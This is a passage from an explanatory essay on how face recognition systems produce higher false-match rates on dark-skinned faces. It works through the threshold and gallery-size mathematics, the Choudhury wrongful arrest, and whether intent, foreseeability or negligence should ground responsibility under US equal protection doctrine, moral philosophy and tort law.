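# Intent and foreseeability in assigning responsibility for harm from automated systems: the case of facial recognition on dark-skinned faces

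## How face recognition makes mistakes, and the degrees of fault

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Airlines use it to board passengers, and police use it to look for suspects. Commercial systems have repeatedly made more errors on dark-skinned faces than on light-skinned ones, usually without anyone wanting that result. Deciding who is responsible for such an error requires knowing how the software goes wrong and being able to describe degrees of fault.

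In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, at his parents' home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city a hundred miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police had run footage of the burglar through face recognition software, which matched it to a mugshot of Choudhury. Police held him for almost ten hours. He said the officers who came to interview him already knew from the pictures that he was the wrong man. The force later told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", though it denies that the arrest was unlawful.

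### From a photograph to a score

The software first looks for a face in the picture and marks a few landmarks on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates and scales the face until the landmarks are in standard positions, and crops out the rest of the picture. A neural network turns the crop into a list of numbers, called the template, and the system uses only templates from then on. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) reports that these steps reduce a surveillance image of about two million pixel values to five landmarks, then to an aligned crop of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112), and finally to 512 numbers.

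No single number in a template represents the width of a nose or the colour of the skin. Developers train the network on large collections of photographs sorted by person, adjusting it until photographs of the same person yield similar templates and photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones. How well the network tells faces of a given kind apart therefore depends partly on how many such faces the collection included.

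A common way to compare two templates *a* and *b* is the cosine similarity:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it drops as they diverge. Other systems measure distance, so a small value suggests a match, as *CipherFace* (2025) explains. Neither result is a probability, so a similarity of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the two photographs show the same person. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to its public tests, adds that developers choose their own scales. Some scores run from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and what a given score means can change from one version of a product to the next.

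Someone then has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Users normally choose a rate of false matches they can accept and set the threshold accordingly, and NIST notes that they often rely on the developer's or supplier's recommendation. That recommendation is based on the developer's internal trials, which may have included a different mix of people from those the system will be used on.

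Errors can also occur before the system compares any faces. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) reports that a commercial forensic system at its default setting found no face in 22% of the images, mostly small faces from surveillance cameras. A different setting cut the failures to 3.3%. A tester who keeps the default therefore excludes most of the hard cases from the test.

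### Three tasks and two errors

People use the term "face recognition" for three tasks, but it fits only verification and identification. The third task is face analysis, in which software labels a single photograph, for instance by guessing whether it shows a man or a woman. Face analysis doesn't compare faces, so it cannot give a person the wrong name. NIST lists the confusion of analysis with recognition among the faults of public reporting. Verification (1:1) checks whether two photographs show the same person, for instance a traveller and the picture in a passport. Identification (1:N) searches for one photograph, the probe, in a database of many people, the gallery. Thames Valley Police carried out an identification, with a probe from the burglary footage and the police national database, which holds around 19 million mugshots, as the gallery.

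Error rates on one task do not carry over to another. A product that often mistakes the sex of dark-skinned women may or may not also be bad at telling them apart, and finding out requires a separate test.

Verification and identification can each fail in two ways. A false positive links photographs of two different people, while a false negative fails to link two photographs of the same person. Testers use two easily confused measures of false positives. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return someone.

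Who suffers from an error depends on what the system is for. The first three rows below follow NIST's examples.

| Use | Task | Effect of a false negative | Effect of a false positive | Who bears the false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over who dispenses drugs | Verification | Inconvenience | Prescription fraud | Some pharmacists |
| Boarding an aircraft | Identification | A paper check by airline staff | A stowaway, or a traveller on the wrong flight | The airline and the immigration records |
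| Watchlist at a stadium | Identification | A wanted person walks in | Wrongful ejection or detention | Bystanders |
| Police search after a crime | Identification | The culprit escapes further investigation | Investigation or arrest of an uninvolved person | Someone whose photograph is in the gallery |

The last two rows differ in who is harmed by a false positive. At the stadium, it is the person in front of the camera. In the police search, the camera had recorded the burglar, but the false positive harmed Choudhury, whose picture was on file because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

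### Why one threshold produces unequal error rates

The two kinds of error have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the example of a camera that under-exposes dark skin, which makes it harder to link two pictures of the same dark-skinned person; better lighting would help. False positive rates differ between groups even when every photograph is excellent. This happens when two strangers from one group typically get higher similarity scores than two strangers from another, which can result from having too few faces of the first group in the training data.

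A small shift in a group's scores can greatly increase its false match rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the scores between strangers follow a bell curve and that the threshold for a match is 4.75 standard deviations above the average. About one comparison in a million will reach it. Suppose that in a second group the average score between strangers is half a standard deviation higher and everything else is the same. The threshold is then only 4.25 standard deviations above that group's average, and about one comparison in 100,000 will reach it. The second group's false match rate is about ten times the first's, even though the two curves would mostly overlap on a graph.

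Shifts of roughly this size do occur. Geradts tested eight systems on computer-generated faces from 18 ancestry groups and found that ancestry shifted the scores for pairs of strangers by 0.42 standard deviations. Correcting for image quality, sex, age and features such as glasses reduced the effect only to 0.35, so poor pictures explain little of it. The exact size is doubtful because the image generator made people in some groups look too much alike, but collections of real faces showed an effect in the same direction. It is harder to explain why the groups hardly differed on generated passport photographs, when NIST finds gaps on high-quality real portraits. Part of the reason may be that NIST uses a stricter threshold, at which a small shift in scores matters more.

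NIST has no record of skin tone. It groups people by country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, so its figures describe West African or South Asian faces and only indirectly describe dark-skinned faces.

NIST points out that a face recognition system in operation usually cannot switch thresholds to suit the demographic group of the person in the probe image, because it would first have to guess the person's ethnicity. The international testing standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, therefore recommends that testers apply one threshold to everybody and measure each group's error rates at that threshold. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), which follows the standard, warns that tests with a separate threshold for each group give "overly optimistic" results on fairness. NIST advises users to set the single threshold for the group with the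 most false positives, which protects that group but causes more missed matches for everyone.

### What a large gallery does

A false match rate of one in a million sounds harmless. It is a rate per comparison, though, and a search makes many comparisons. If the system compares the probe with each of the *N* people in the gallery, and the comparisons are independent, each one correctly stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. All *N* of them stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance that at least one does not is

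FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a gallery of 100,000 people, about 9.5% of such searches return an innocent person if the FMR is one in a million, and about 63% do if it is one in 100,000. These are the two false match rates from the bell-curve example, so a shift of half a standard deviation would produce this difference between two groups.

While *N* times FMR is small, the formula reduces to FPIR ≈ N × FMR, so a gallery ten times as large produces ten times as many false positives. NIST gives the example of a casino that keeps photographs of 500 known cheats. At an FMR of one in a million, a search for an honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of returning a cheat. With 10,000 visitors a day, the staff should expect five false alarms daily. On the same model, searching a gallery of 19 million mugshots at that FMR would be almost certain to return a false candidate. To get the chance back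 to 9.5%, the police would need an FMR of about one in 190 million, which is why large galleries need higher thresholds.

The mix of people in the gallery also affects the number of false positives. In another of NIST's examples, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, the FMR is one in 100,000 between women and one in ten million between men, and the system never confuses a woman with a man. A thousand searches for women who are not in the gallery then produce about 200 false positives, while a thousand such searches for men produce 8. Women account for nearly all the errors despite being a minority of the gallery. A test report that gave only the total, 208 false positives in 2,000 searches, would show a rate of about one in ten and hide the difference between women and men.

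NIST describes this as the product of three factors: who gets searched, how often the algorithm confuses members of each group with one another, and who is in the gallery. False positives mostly occur within a group. In NIST's tests, which compared people from distant regions of the world, they were perhaps 10 to 100 times rarer across groups. If the software misidentifies a South Asian burglar from a photograph, the innocent person it returns will probably also be South Asian.

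The formula holds only for algorithms that carry out a search as *N* separate comparisons and then sort the results, and NIST warns that some do not. Some developers adjust each score based on the other scores from the same search. Others arrange the gallery in advance as a graph or index and never compare the probe with most of it. With some of these algorithms, the false positive rate stays roughly flat as the gallery grows, and demographic gaps may behave differently. A buyer of such a product cannot calculate its search errors from a one-to-one test and has to test searches directly.

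The formula also does not apply to systems without a threshold. Police systems have historically returned a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every face on that list is a false positive and the FPIR is 100%, for light-skinned and dark-skinned suspects alike. Human checking is then the only safeguard against arresting the person at the top of the list.

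### The degrees of fault

Lawyers grade fault mostly by the agent's state of mind. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for US criminal statutes, has four grades: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below these and requires no fault.

A single false match, with the outward facts held fixed, can show the differences. A police force searches its mugshots for a burglar, the system returns a dark-skinned man who had nothing to do with the crime, and officers arrest him. The person whose fault is in question is the manager who bought the system and approved its threshold.

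Suppose the manager wants dark-skinned men off the streets and chose a low threshold because false matches would give officers a pretext to arrest them. The harm is then intended, meaning that it is her aim or a means to her aim. If the system had made no mistakes on dark-skinned faces, her plan would have failed.

In another version of the case, she wants only to catch burglars. But she has read the test results and is practically certain that, over a year of searches, the system will lead officers to the doors of innocent dark-skinned men. She would be glad if it did not. Her degree of fault is knowledge, because she foresees the harm but does not intend it.

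A reckless manager is less sure. She has heard that similar products often confuse dark-skinned faces and realises that hers may well do the same, but she signs anyway because a test would delay the launch. Recklessness means going ahead despite being aware of a substantial and unjustified risk.

It never occurs to the negligent manager that error rates might differ by group. Published tests had suggested that they might, and she is at fault for not asking for the figures before signing, as a reasonable person in her job would have done.

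Finally, she may have done everything anyone could ask: she set a cautious threshold, trained the officers and commissioned an independent test, which found no gap. If the match is still false, the force must pay under strict liability. English law treats false imprisonment in roughly this way, since the person detained need not prove that the police were careless and the police must show that they had lawful grounds. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* lists false imprisonment among the grounds of Choudhury's claim, alongside data protection, the right to private life and the Equality Act 2010.

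The knowing manager differs from the negligent one in that she foresaw the harm, while for the negligent one it was only foreseeable. A harm is foreseen if the agent expected it, and foreseeable if a reasonable person in the agent's place would have expected it, whether or not the agent did. Showing that a manager foresaw the harm requires evidence of what she knew, such as her emails or a report on her desk, while showing that it was foreseeable requires evidence of what researchers had published and what careful buyers were doing at the time. A gap that nobody could have expected in one year may therefore be foreseeable a few years later.

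Recklessness is harder to distinguish from knowledge when a system runs many searches. The manager does not foresee the arrest of this particular man, but if her force runs 1,000 searches a month for people who are not in the gallery, at an FPIR of 9.5%, she can expect about 95 false candidates. Although the risk in a single search is modest, some wrongful suspicion is close to certain over a year. Whether she "knew" depends on whether one judges the single search or the policy of searching.

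Foreseeability also depends on which harm is meant. A wrongful arrest is a different harm from a risk of wrongful arrest that falls mainly on one group. A manager who has seen only an overall rate, like the 208 in 2,000 above, can foresee wrongful arrests without knowing that the risk is unequal.

### Developer, deployer and operator

The manager is only one of the people whose conduct might matter. The developer builds the system, the deployer adopts it, and the operator acts on its output. In Choudhury's case the developer was Cognitec, a German company. There were two deployers, the Home Office (the British interior ministry), which procured the algorithm, and Thames Valley Police, which chose to use it. The operators were the officers who judged the match and decided on the arrest.

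The developer, the deployer and the operator each control a different part of the outcome. The developer largely determines how often the algorithm confuses two different people from the same demographic group. The deployer decides whose photographs stay in the gallery and what kinds of searches to run, and usually makes the final decision on the match threshold. The operator decides how much weight to give a candidate match as evidence.

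This division lets each party blame another. Thames Valley Police told Wilding and Booth that the arrest was based on the officers' own visual assessment after the software had produced a match, which attributes the mistake to the officers rather than the software. Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, also puts much of the blame on the officers. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor and hardly neutral, but some of the warning signs he lists are matters of record: Choudhury lived a hundred miles from the crime, had no convictions, and his database photograph was more than four years old. Under national guidance, officers were supposed to treat a match only as an investigative lead.

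An operator can ignore a deployer's sound rule. A Kentucky police department's policy treats a match only as a lead, but a lawsuit accuses one of its detectives of relying on a match alone to arrest the wrong man for check fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2026. Detroit police's 2020 arrest of Robert Williams after another false match is the best-known example of the same problem.

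There are three competing views on how to judge a performance gap, meaning a difference in error rate between demographic groups. The first is that the gap is discrimination only if somebody intended it. The second requires only that the harm was foreseeable and that somebody failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. The third is that unequal results are enough, and whoever relies on the system must justify them regardless of what anyone intended or could have foreseen.

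## The view that discrimination requires intent

People who hold that a performance gap is discrimination only if somebody intended it can still agree that the product was bad, that the developer was careless and that a wrongly arrested man deserves compensation. They deny only that carelessness becomes discrimination when it happens to harm mostly one group.

People who hold this view have good reasons for separating discrimination from unequal effects. Almost any rule that covers a large population burdens some groups more than others, if only because groups differ in income, age and schooling. Calling someone a discriminator is also a serious accusation. It normally implies that the person thinks less of certain people or wishes them ill, which isn't true of an engineer who never thought about skin tone. Finally, developers can comply with a ban on intentional harm, but they can't promise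 equal error rates for every group that a tester might later compare.

### The American constitutional rule

The most developed version of this view is in US constitutional law. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts read a similar limit on the federal government into the Fifth Amendment. These limits apply to public bodies such as police departments, but not to private software companies, which are subject to statutes instead.

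In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Washington v. Davis* (1976), two Black applicants rejected by the Washington, D.C., police department challenged its use of Test 21, a vocabulary and reading test on which recruits needed 40 points out of 80. Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants. Nobody alleged that the department had intended to exclude them, and 44% of its recruits since August 1969 had been Black. Applying a standard from employment legislation, an appeals court still found a constitutional violation because the department had not shown that the test predicted job performance.

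The Supreme Court reversed. Writing for the majority, Justice White reasoned that a white applicant who failed the test could hardly claim a denial of equal protection merely because other people scored higher. A Black applicant with the same score had received the same treatment, and the failures of other Black applicants did not change that. White also worried that a rule against unequal effects might invalidate "a whole range of tax, welfare, public service, regulatory, and licensing statutes" that weigh more on the poor, and therefore on the average Black person. Congress could adopt such a rule for a particular field, as it had for employment, but the Court would not read one into the Constitution.

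The comparison with the white applicant only partly carries over from a single pass mark to a single face recognition threshold. The Court had evidence that Test 21 predicted success in police training for Black and white recruits alike. But a given similarity score is weaker evidence against someone from a group in which images of different people tend to get higher similarity scores. Two men who score just above the threshold are then formally treated the same, although the evidence against one of them is weaker. White's worry about tax and licensing laws does not depend on this comparison, so it still applies.

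*Davis* did not settle whether lawmakers intend a law's effect on a group if they know exactly what that effect will be. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). According to *Discriminatory Impact and Intent Under the Equal Protection Clause* (Weinzweig, 1983), it was the first sex discrimination case under the clause to depend directly on the impact of a neutral law. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above all non-veterans, whatever their scores. In 1971 Helen Feeney, a state employee for 12 years, earned the second-highest mark for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. Two years later she came third in another examination, and the state placed her behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had lower marks. More than 98% of the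 state's veterans were men. The lower court concluded that the law's effect on women was so inevitable that it could not have been unintended.

The Supreme Court agreed that the legislators must have known how the law would affect women. But it held that a "discriminatory purpose" requires more than awareness of consequences. The legislators must have chosen or reaffirmed the law at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effects on women. The evidence suggested they had not, since the preference began as help for ageing Civil War veterans, covered women who had served, and disadvantaged a great many men. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, counted 1,867,000 disadvantaged men and 2,954,000 disadvantaged women, and thought the number of men large enough to refute the claim that the law was intended to favour men over women.

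*Feeney* requires purpose, so a police manager who buys a face recognition system to get a pretext for arrests violates the Equal Protection Clause, but one who foresees wrongful arrests and regrets them does not. A public agency whose own developers never thought about skin tone would have an easier defence than Massachusetts had, because the state's legislators knew that most veterans were men.

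Two of the nine justices dissented. Justice Marshall wrote that a legislature can want to help one group and hold back another at the same time. He argued that when the foreseeable impact is so lopsided, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice. He pointed to an exemption for vacancies "especially calling for women", which lasted until 1971 and in practice had steered women into low-grade clerical work. Marshall and the majority agreed that the case depended on the legislature's purpose, but they disagreed about which side should lose when the evidence leaves that purpose in doubt.

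### Proving a purpose, and who may sue

Officials seldom write down a wish to harm a minority, so in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) the U.S. Supreme Court explained how plaintiffs can prove discriminatory intent from circumstantial evidence. A Chicago suburb, where 27 of 64,000 residents were Black in 1970, had refused to rezone land for 190 subsidised homes that would probably have been racially mixed. The Court said that plaintiffs must show that race was "a motivating factor" in such a decision, but not that it was the only or main one. They can point to the size of the impact, the history of the decision, a suspicious sequence of events, departures from normal procedure, and what the decision-makers said at the time. If they succeed, the public body can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the discriminatory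 motive.

The housing developer lost because the village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959, the rezoning request had gone through the usual steps, and the officials' recorded remarks were almost all about zoning. The Court said it would have been "a far different case" if the village had switched the land to single-family zoning after learning of the developer's plans.

Someone suing a police department over its face recognition system would look for similar signs of intent. Perhaps the department normally asks suppliers for error rates by group but skipped that step this time, or it lowered the match threshold only for searches in a mostly Black district. The performance gap would be a place to start. In a footnote to *Feeney*, the Court accepted that inevitable harm to a group can support a strong inference that officials wanted it, but added that "an inference is a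 working tool, not a synonym for proof". So the intent rule is less demanding than it sounds when there is evidence of how a decision was made. A typical performance gap leaves very little such evidence, because it may come from which photographs went into a training collection years earlier, at a company that held no hearing and kept no minutes about the choice.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, as many police departments do. Section 601 contains the prohibition, and section 602 lets federal agencies write regulations to carry it out. The Justice Department used section 602 to forbid methods that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. Martha Sandoval relied on that regulation to challenge Alabama's decision to hold its driving-licence examinations only in English. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001),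 the U.S. Supreme Court held that private people may sue under section 601, which covers only intentional discrimination, but may not sue to enforce the regulation on effects. The vote was 5 to 4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Actions to Sue for Civil Rights Violations in Federally Assisted Programs*.

The Court assumed that the regulation was valid and left its enforcement to the agencies that distribute federal funds. A person arrested on a false match therefore needs evidence of discriminatory purpose to bring a private claim under Title VI, however large and well documented the gap in error rates. Without that evidence, the person must rely on federal officials to act, and in 2025 the federal government began to retreat from rules against discriminatory effects.

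### Why an attitude might be the wrong itself

White's worry about tax laws is a reason for judges to be cautious, and someone could share it while thinking that unintended discrimination is just as bad as intended discrimination. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that discrimination is wrong because of what the agent thinks of other people.

Larry Alexander, an American legal philosopher, defended a version of this view in his 1992 article *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong?* By bias he means the judgement that members of some group have less moral worth than others. Acting on bias is wrong regardless of the consequences, because the judgement is mistaken and denies people the respect they are due. Other forms of discrimination, such as relying on a generalisation about a group, are wrong only if their effects on society make them so. A developer who never thought about skin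 tone made no judgement about anyone's worth, so she did not commit the wrong that a bigot commits. She may still have acted wrongly, depending on how much harm followed and what preventing it would have required.

Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) defines discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another, where a difference in how the agent regards the two with respect to some trait helps to explain the treatment. The developer did not regard anyone as dark-skinned or light-skinned, so on this definition she probably did not discriminate. But Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful, by which he means that the agent fails to give other people's interests and autonomy their proper weight when deciding what to do. A person can fail in that way without hostility, by not considering someone, so the developer may still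 have shown the disrespect that makes discrimination wrong.

The doctrine of double effect gives the intent view more general support. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its usual modern form, it permits an act with a harmful effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent aims only at the good effect, the harm is not the means to that effect, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. The standard example compares two wartime pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, expecting to kill civilians who live beside it, and the other bombs the civilians to break the enemy's morale. The same number of people die, yet many find the second pilot's act worse because he uses the deaths to achieve his aim.

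The manager who seeks a pretext for arrests resembles the second pilot, because her plan depends on false matches. The manager who knows about the gap and regrets it resembles the first. This manager must still meet the doctrine's last condition, so she has to ask whether catching more burglars is worth the wrongful arrests, and presumably whether a stricter threshold would catch nearly as many. *Feeney* requires no such weighing. Once the court finds no discriminatory purpose and no other suspect classification, the law needs only a rational basis. Double effect is therefore a poor basis for claiming that only intent matters, though it supports the more modest claim that intended harm is worse than foreseen harm, other things equal.

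The doctrine of double effect does not easily cover a developer who never thought about skin tone. She neither intended the harm nor used it as a means, but she never weighed it either. If a broader set of training images would have removed much of the gap in accuracy at modest cost, the harm was needless, and her inattention does not make it proportionate.

T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that intentions mostly bear on how we should assess the agent and only rarely on whether the act was permissible. A pilot deciding whether he may bomb a factory should look at the target and the houses around it, and would learn little by examining his own motives. Similarly, whether a police force may use a system depends on its error rates and the alternatives. If Scanlon is right, the intent view is about how harshly to judge the people involved, and whether to use the system has to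 be decided on other grounds.

### What people say in experiments

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary judgement follows intent in this way. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies comparing reactions to gender discrimination in hiring by people and by algorithms. More than 3,900 people from Canada, Norway and the United States took part, according to Gaskell's *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated. Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold the company legally liable in that case, and that they gave a company less credit when an algorithm, rather than its employees, reduced gender inequality.

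The researchers' explanation is that people do not think of a machine as having prejudiced motives. In one of the studies, which involved more than 150 technology workers in Norway, even those who reported knowing more about artificial intelligence were less outraged by the algorithm, so ignorance of how such systems work is an unlikely cause. Consistent with the researchers' explanation, participants in another study became more outraged when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had built the hiring algorithm.

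This is roughly how people would react if they held the intent view, but that does not show that the reaction is right. A woman denied a job by biased software loses as much as one turned away by a sexist manager, and a critic could say that the experiments show people making a mistake from which companies profit. People can also think something is wrong without being outraged by it, as when they calmly judge that an engineer should be held responsible for a collapsed bridge. The studies concern gender and hiring, so applying them to police searches and skin tone takes some extrapolation.

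Another line of research suggests that people use the word "intentionally" more loosely than the Supreme Court does. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who is told that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much money as possible. Some participants read a version with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of the others said that he helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill and does not care that this will move the soldiers into enemy fire or, in the other version, out of it. Of those who read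 the first version, 77% said that he intentionally moved the soldiers into enemy fire, while 30% of the others said that he intentionally moved them out of it.

The chairman resembles the legislators in *Feeney* in that he knows about the harm but does not act because of it. Most people in the park still thought he caused the harm intentionally. This is a problem for defenders of the intent rule who appeal to the ordinary meaning of doing something on purpose, at least where a developer knows that its product is less accurate on dark-skinned faces and sells it anyway.

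Researchers disagree about what else the result shows. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of this research, divides the proposed explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that do not. If the concept itself is sensitive to good and bad, the answers are evidence about what intention means. But people may also have called the harm intentional because they wanted to blame the chairman and the question offered them no better way to do so. He had been told of the harm and dismissed it. The developer who never thought about skin tone had no warning to dismiss, so we can learn little about her from Knobe's figures. A survey also cannot settle whether foreseen harm should count as much as intended harm, because that is a question about what people ought to think.

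### Objections and replies

A neural network has no intentions, and a company's intentions are spread among its staff. One employee collected the photographs, another designed the training, a manager set the launch date, and a police force later chose the threshold. Possibly none of them faced a choice between dark-skinned and light-skinned faces. Critics say that looking for intent is hopeless in such a setting. Justice Stevens saw a similar problem with legislatures. In his separate opinion in *Davis*, he called it unrealistic to make victims uncover what officials were thinking, or to strike down a sound law because one participant had a bad motive. A law conscripting clerics, he wrote, should not fall "because an atheist voted for it". He preferred to look at what actually happened, and thought the line between purpose and impact was less clear than the majority opinion suggested.

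Defenders of this view can reply that courts already infer the purposes of councils and companies from their records, and that the *Arlington Heights* method works as well for a product-approval meeting as for a zoning board. They can add that if a thorough search finds no discriminatory purpose, there probably was none. This seems a fair answer about what discrimination is, but it is much less satisfactory as a rule of procedure, because the person who has to conduct the search has often just been released from police custody, and the other side holds the records.

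Critics also complain that an intent rule rewards developers for not looking for gaps in accuracy. A developer for a public agency who tests, finds a gap and carries on does create a document that a plaintiff could use to argue that she "reaffirmed" the system because of the gap. But the complaint is a little unfair, because under *Feeney* even knowledge is not purpose, so she has not automatically discriminated. The more serious defect is that the rule gives her no reason to test. Criminal courts treat people who deliberately avoid confirming a suspicion as if they knew the truth, but that approach does not help here because *Feeney* requires purpose, not just knowledge.

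A better reply comes from the older jury cases that the majority cited in *Davis*. In *Hill v. Texas* (1942), there were no Black jurors, and the commissioners had not tried to find out which Black residents were eligible. The majority in *Davis* accepted that those two facts together could make an initial case of discriminatory purpose, which the state then had to rebut. So a failure to look can be evidence of intent. But the commissioners' job was to find eligible jurors, and the exclusion was complete. The analogy is much weaker for a developer whose product works on most dark-skinned faces, only less reliably.

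The strongest objection to the intent view is that indifference can itself be disrespectful. David Strauss, a constitutional scholar, proposed in 1989 that courts should ask whether officials would have made the same decision if its burden had fallen on white people. One can ask the same question about the developer. Suppose an early version of her product had confused light-skinned strangers ten times as often as dark-skinned ones. If her team would have noticed within days and delayed the launch, then they overlooked errors affecting dark-skinned people that they would have treated as a defect had they affected light-skinned people. On Eidelson's account of disrespect, that may be a wrong even though nobody wished anyone harm.

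A defender might answer that engineers notice errors on faces like their own, and that a mostly light-skinned team would have caught errors on light-skinned faces and missed those on dark-skinned faces without valuing anybody less. This could well be true of many developers. It is very hard for others, and perhaps for the developer herself, to tell whether she overlooked a group by accident or because its members mattered less to her. The evidence that could help is mostly about her conduct: which faces she tested, which warnings she received, and how carefully she checked for faults that would have affected people like herself. Someone trying to prove negligence would look for much the same evidence, but would not need to decide what was in her mind.

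## The view that foreseeable harm is enough

People who think foreseeable harm is enough hold a developer responsible for a system's worse performance on dark-skinned faces if a reasonable developer would have expected it and done something about it. They can hold her responsible without knowing why she overlooked these faces, but they may judge her more harshly if it was because dark-skinned people mattered less to her.

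People who hold this view model responsibility on negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with careless harm. Drivers and manufacturers have to pay for injuries they never wanted, and few people find this unfair, because they could have taken precautions and their victims usually could not. A negligence rule also gives developers a reason to test their systems, which an intent rule does not. A developer's failure to test on dark-skinned faces counts against her if a careful developer would have done so.

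### The elements of negligence

Someone who sues for negligence must usually prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Each of these elements is open to question when the claim concerns a performance gap.

A duty of care is easiest to establish against a company whose product can injure strangers. A carmaker owes one to pedestrians who never bought its cars, because it can foresee that bad brakes will hurt them. A developer that sells face recognition to police can foresee just as easily that a false match may bring officers to a stranger's door. The police's own duty to the people they investigate is more doubtful. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2007 that police owe them a duty of care, but many American courts have refused to recognise one, partly for fear of making officers timid.

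Breach means doing less than a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position. The standard is objective, so a developer who did her best can still fall short of it. Judges weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm, a test that the American judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula.

Many of the careless acts that could produce an accuracy gap happen when a company chooses its training photographs. Pasquale (2019), in *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development*, proposes that judges examine this stage. He separates inaccurate data, such as medical records full of mistakes, from inappropriate data, such as collections that do not represent the people a system will be judging. He thinks a company should not offer its software for use on everybody until it has some idea of how its collection compares with the wider population, even if it truthfully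 reports how well the software does on the faces in that collection. A company that goes ahead without this knowledge should, in his view, answer for the predictable errors, particularly if it kept quiet about the limits of its data. He would add punitive damages for companies that use faulty data repeatedly or wilfully.

The standard of care also changes over time. Pasquale imagines a company that in 2025 still relies on a voice database from 2020 for critical work, although researchers have since learned whose accents the database lacks. The company may be at fault even if the database was acceptable in 2020. Proving this requires knowing where the data came from, so he also wants companies to record their data sources, as American rules on medical data already encourage.

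He expects developers to reply that they disclosed the problem in a disclaimer and that the buyer should have corrected for it. This is a poor answer to someone like Choudhury, who bought nothing and never saw a contract. A warning to the police protects him only if they act on it. The company that supplied the photographs may also owe a duty. *Duties for datasets* argues that this duty is more appropriate when, for example, the provider intends the data for a risky use, actively influences what the finished system does, and publishes the data without restrictions or warnings.

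Causation requires a comparison with what would have happened if the defendant had taken care. Suppose that a system falsely matches dark-skinned men in 10 of every million comparisons, and that a carefully trained system would have done so in only 1. At most a tenth of the men whom the first system wrongly matched could also have been wrongly matched by the second. For any one of them, the chance that careful training would have spared him is therefore at least

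1 − 1/10 = 0.9

Civil courts generally ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the harm, so he should succeed on this point. But the relevant comparison is with what a reasonable developer would have achieved at the time, which may have been well short of equal error rates. If reasonable care would have removed only half of the excess, bringing the rate down to 5.5 per million, the guaranteed minimum falls to 1 − 5.5/10 = 0.45, and these figures alone no longer prove his case.

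The developer will also blame the officers who made the arrest without properly checking the match. Courts commonly ask whether that later carelessness was foreseeable. A company that sells to police forces can foresee that some officers will trust its product too much.

Finally, negligence requires damage, so nobody can sue over a system with a large accuracy gap if no police force has used it yet. After an arrest, the claim belongs to the person arrested, who does not have to show that the system worked better for anyone else. A light-skinned man arrested because of the same careless training would have the same claim, so a finding of negligence does not establish that anybody discriminated.

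### Whether discrimination can be negligent

Oppenheimer (1993) argued in *Negligent Discrimination* that carelessness can itself be a form of discrimination. He was writing about Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment. Páez (2021) explains in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* that American courts had developed two kinds of claim under Title VII. Disparate treatment requires intent, as an intentional tort does, while disparate impact resembles strict liability. Oppenheimer proposed a third, modelled on negligence. Under his proposal, an employer owes workers and applicants a duty to protect them from discrimination, and breaches it if it knew or should have known that its selection method had discriminatory effects it could have prevented. In particular, an employer acts unreasonably if it passes over a less discriminatory method that would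 have met its legitimate needs.

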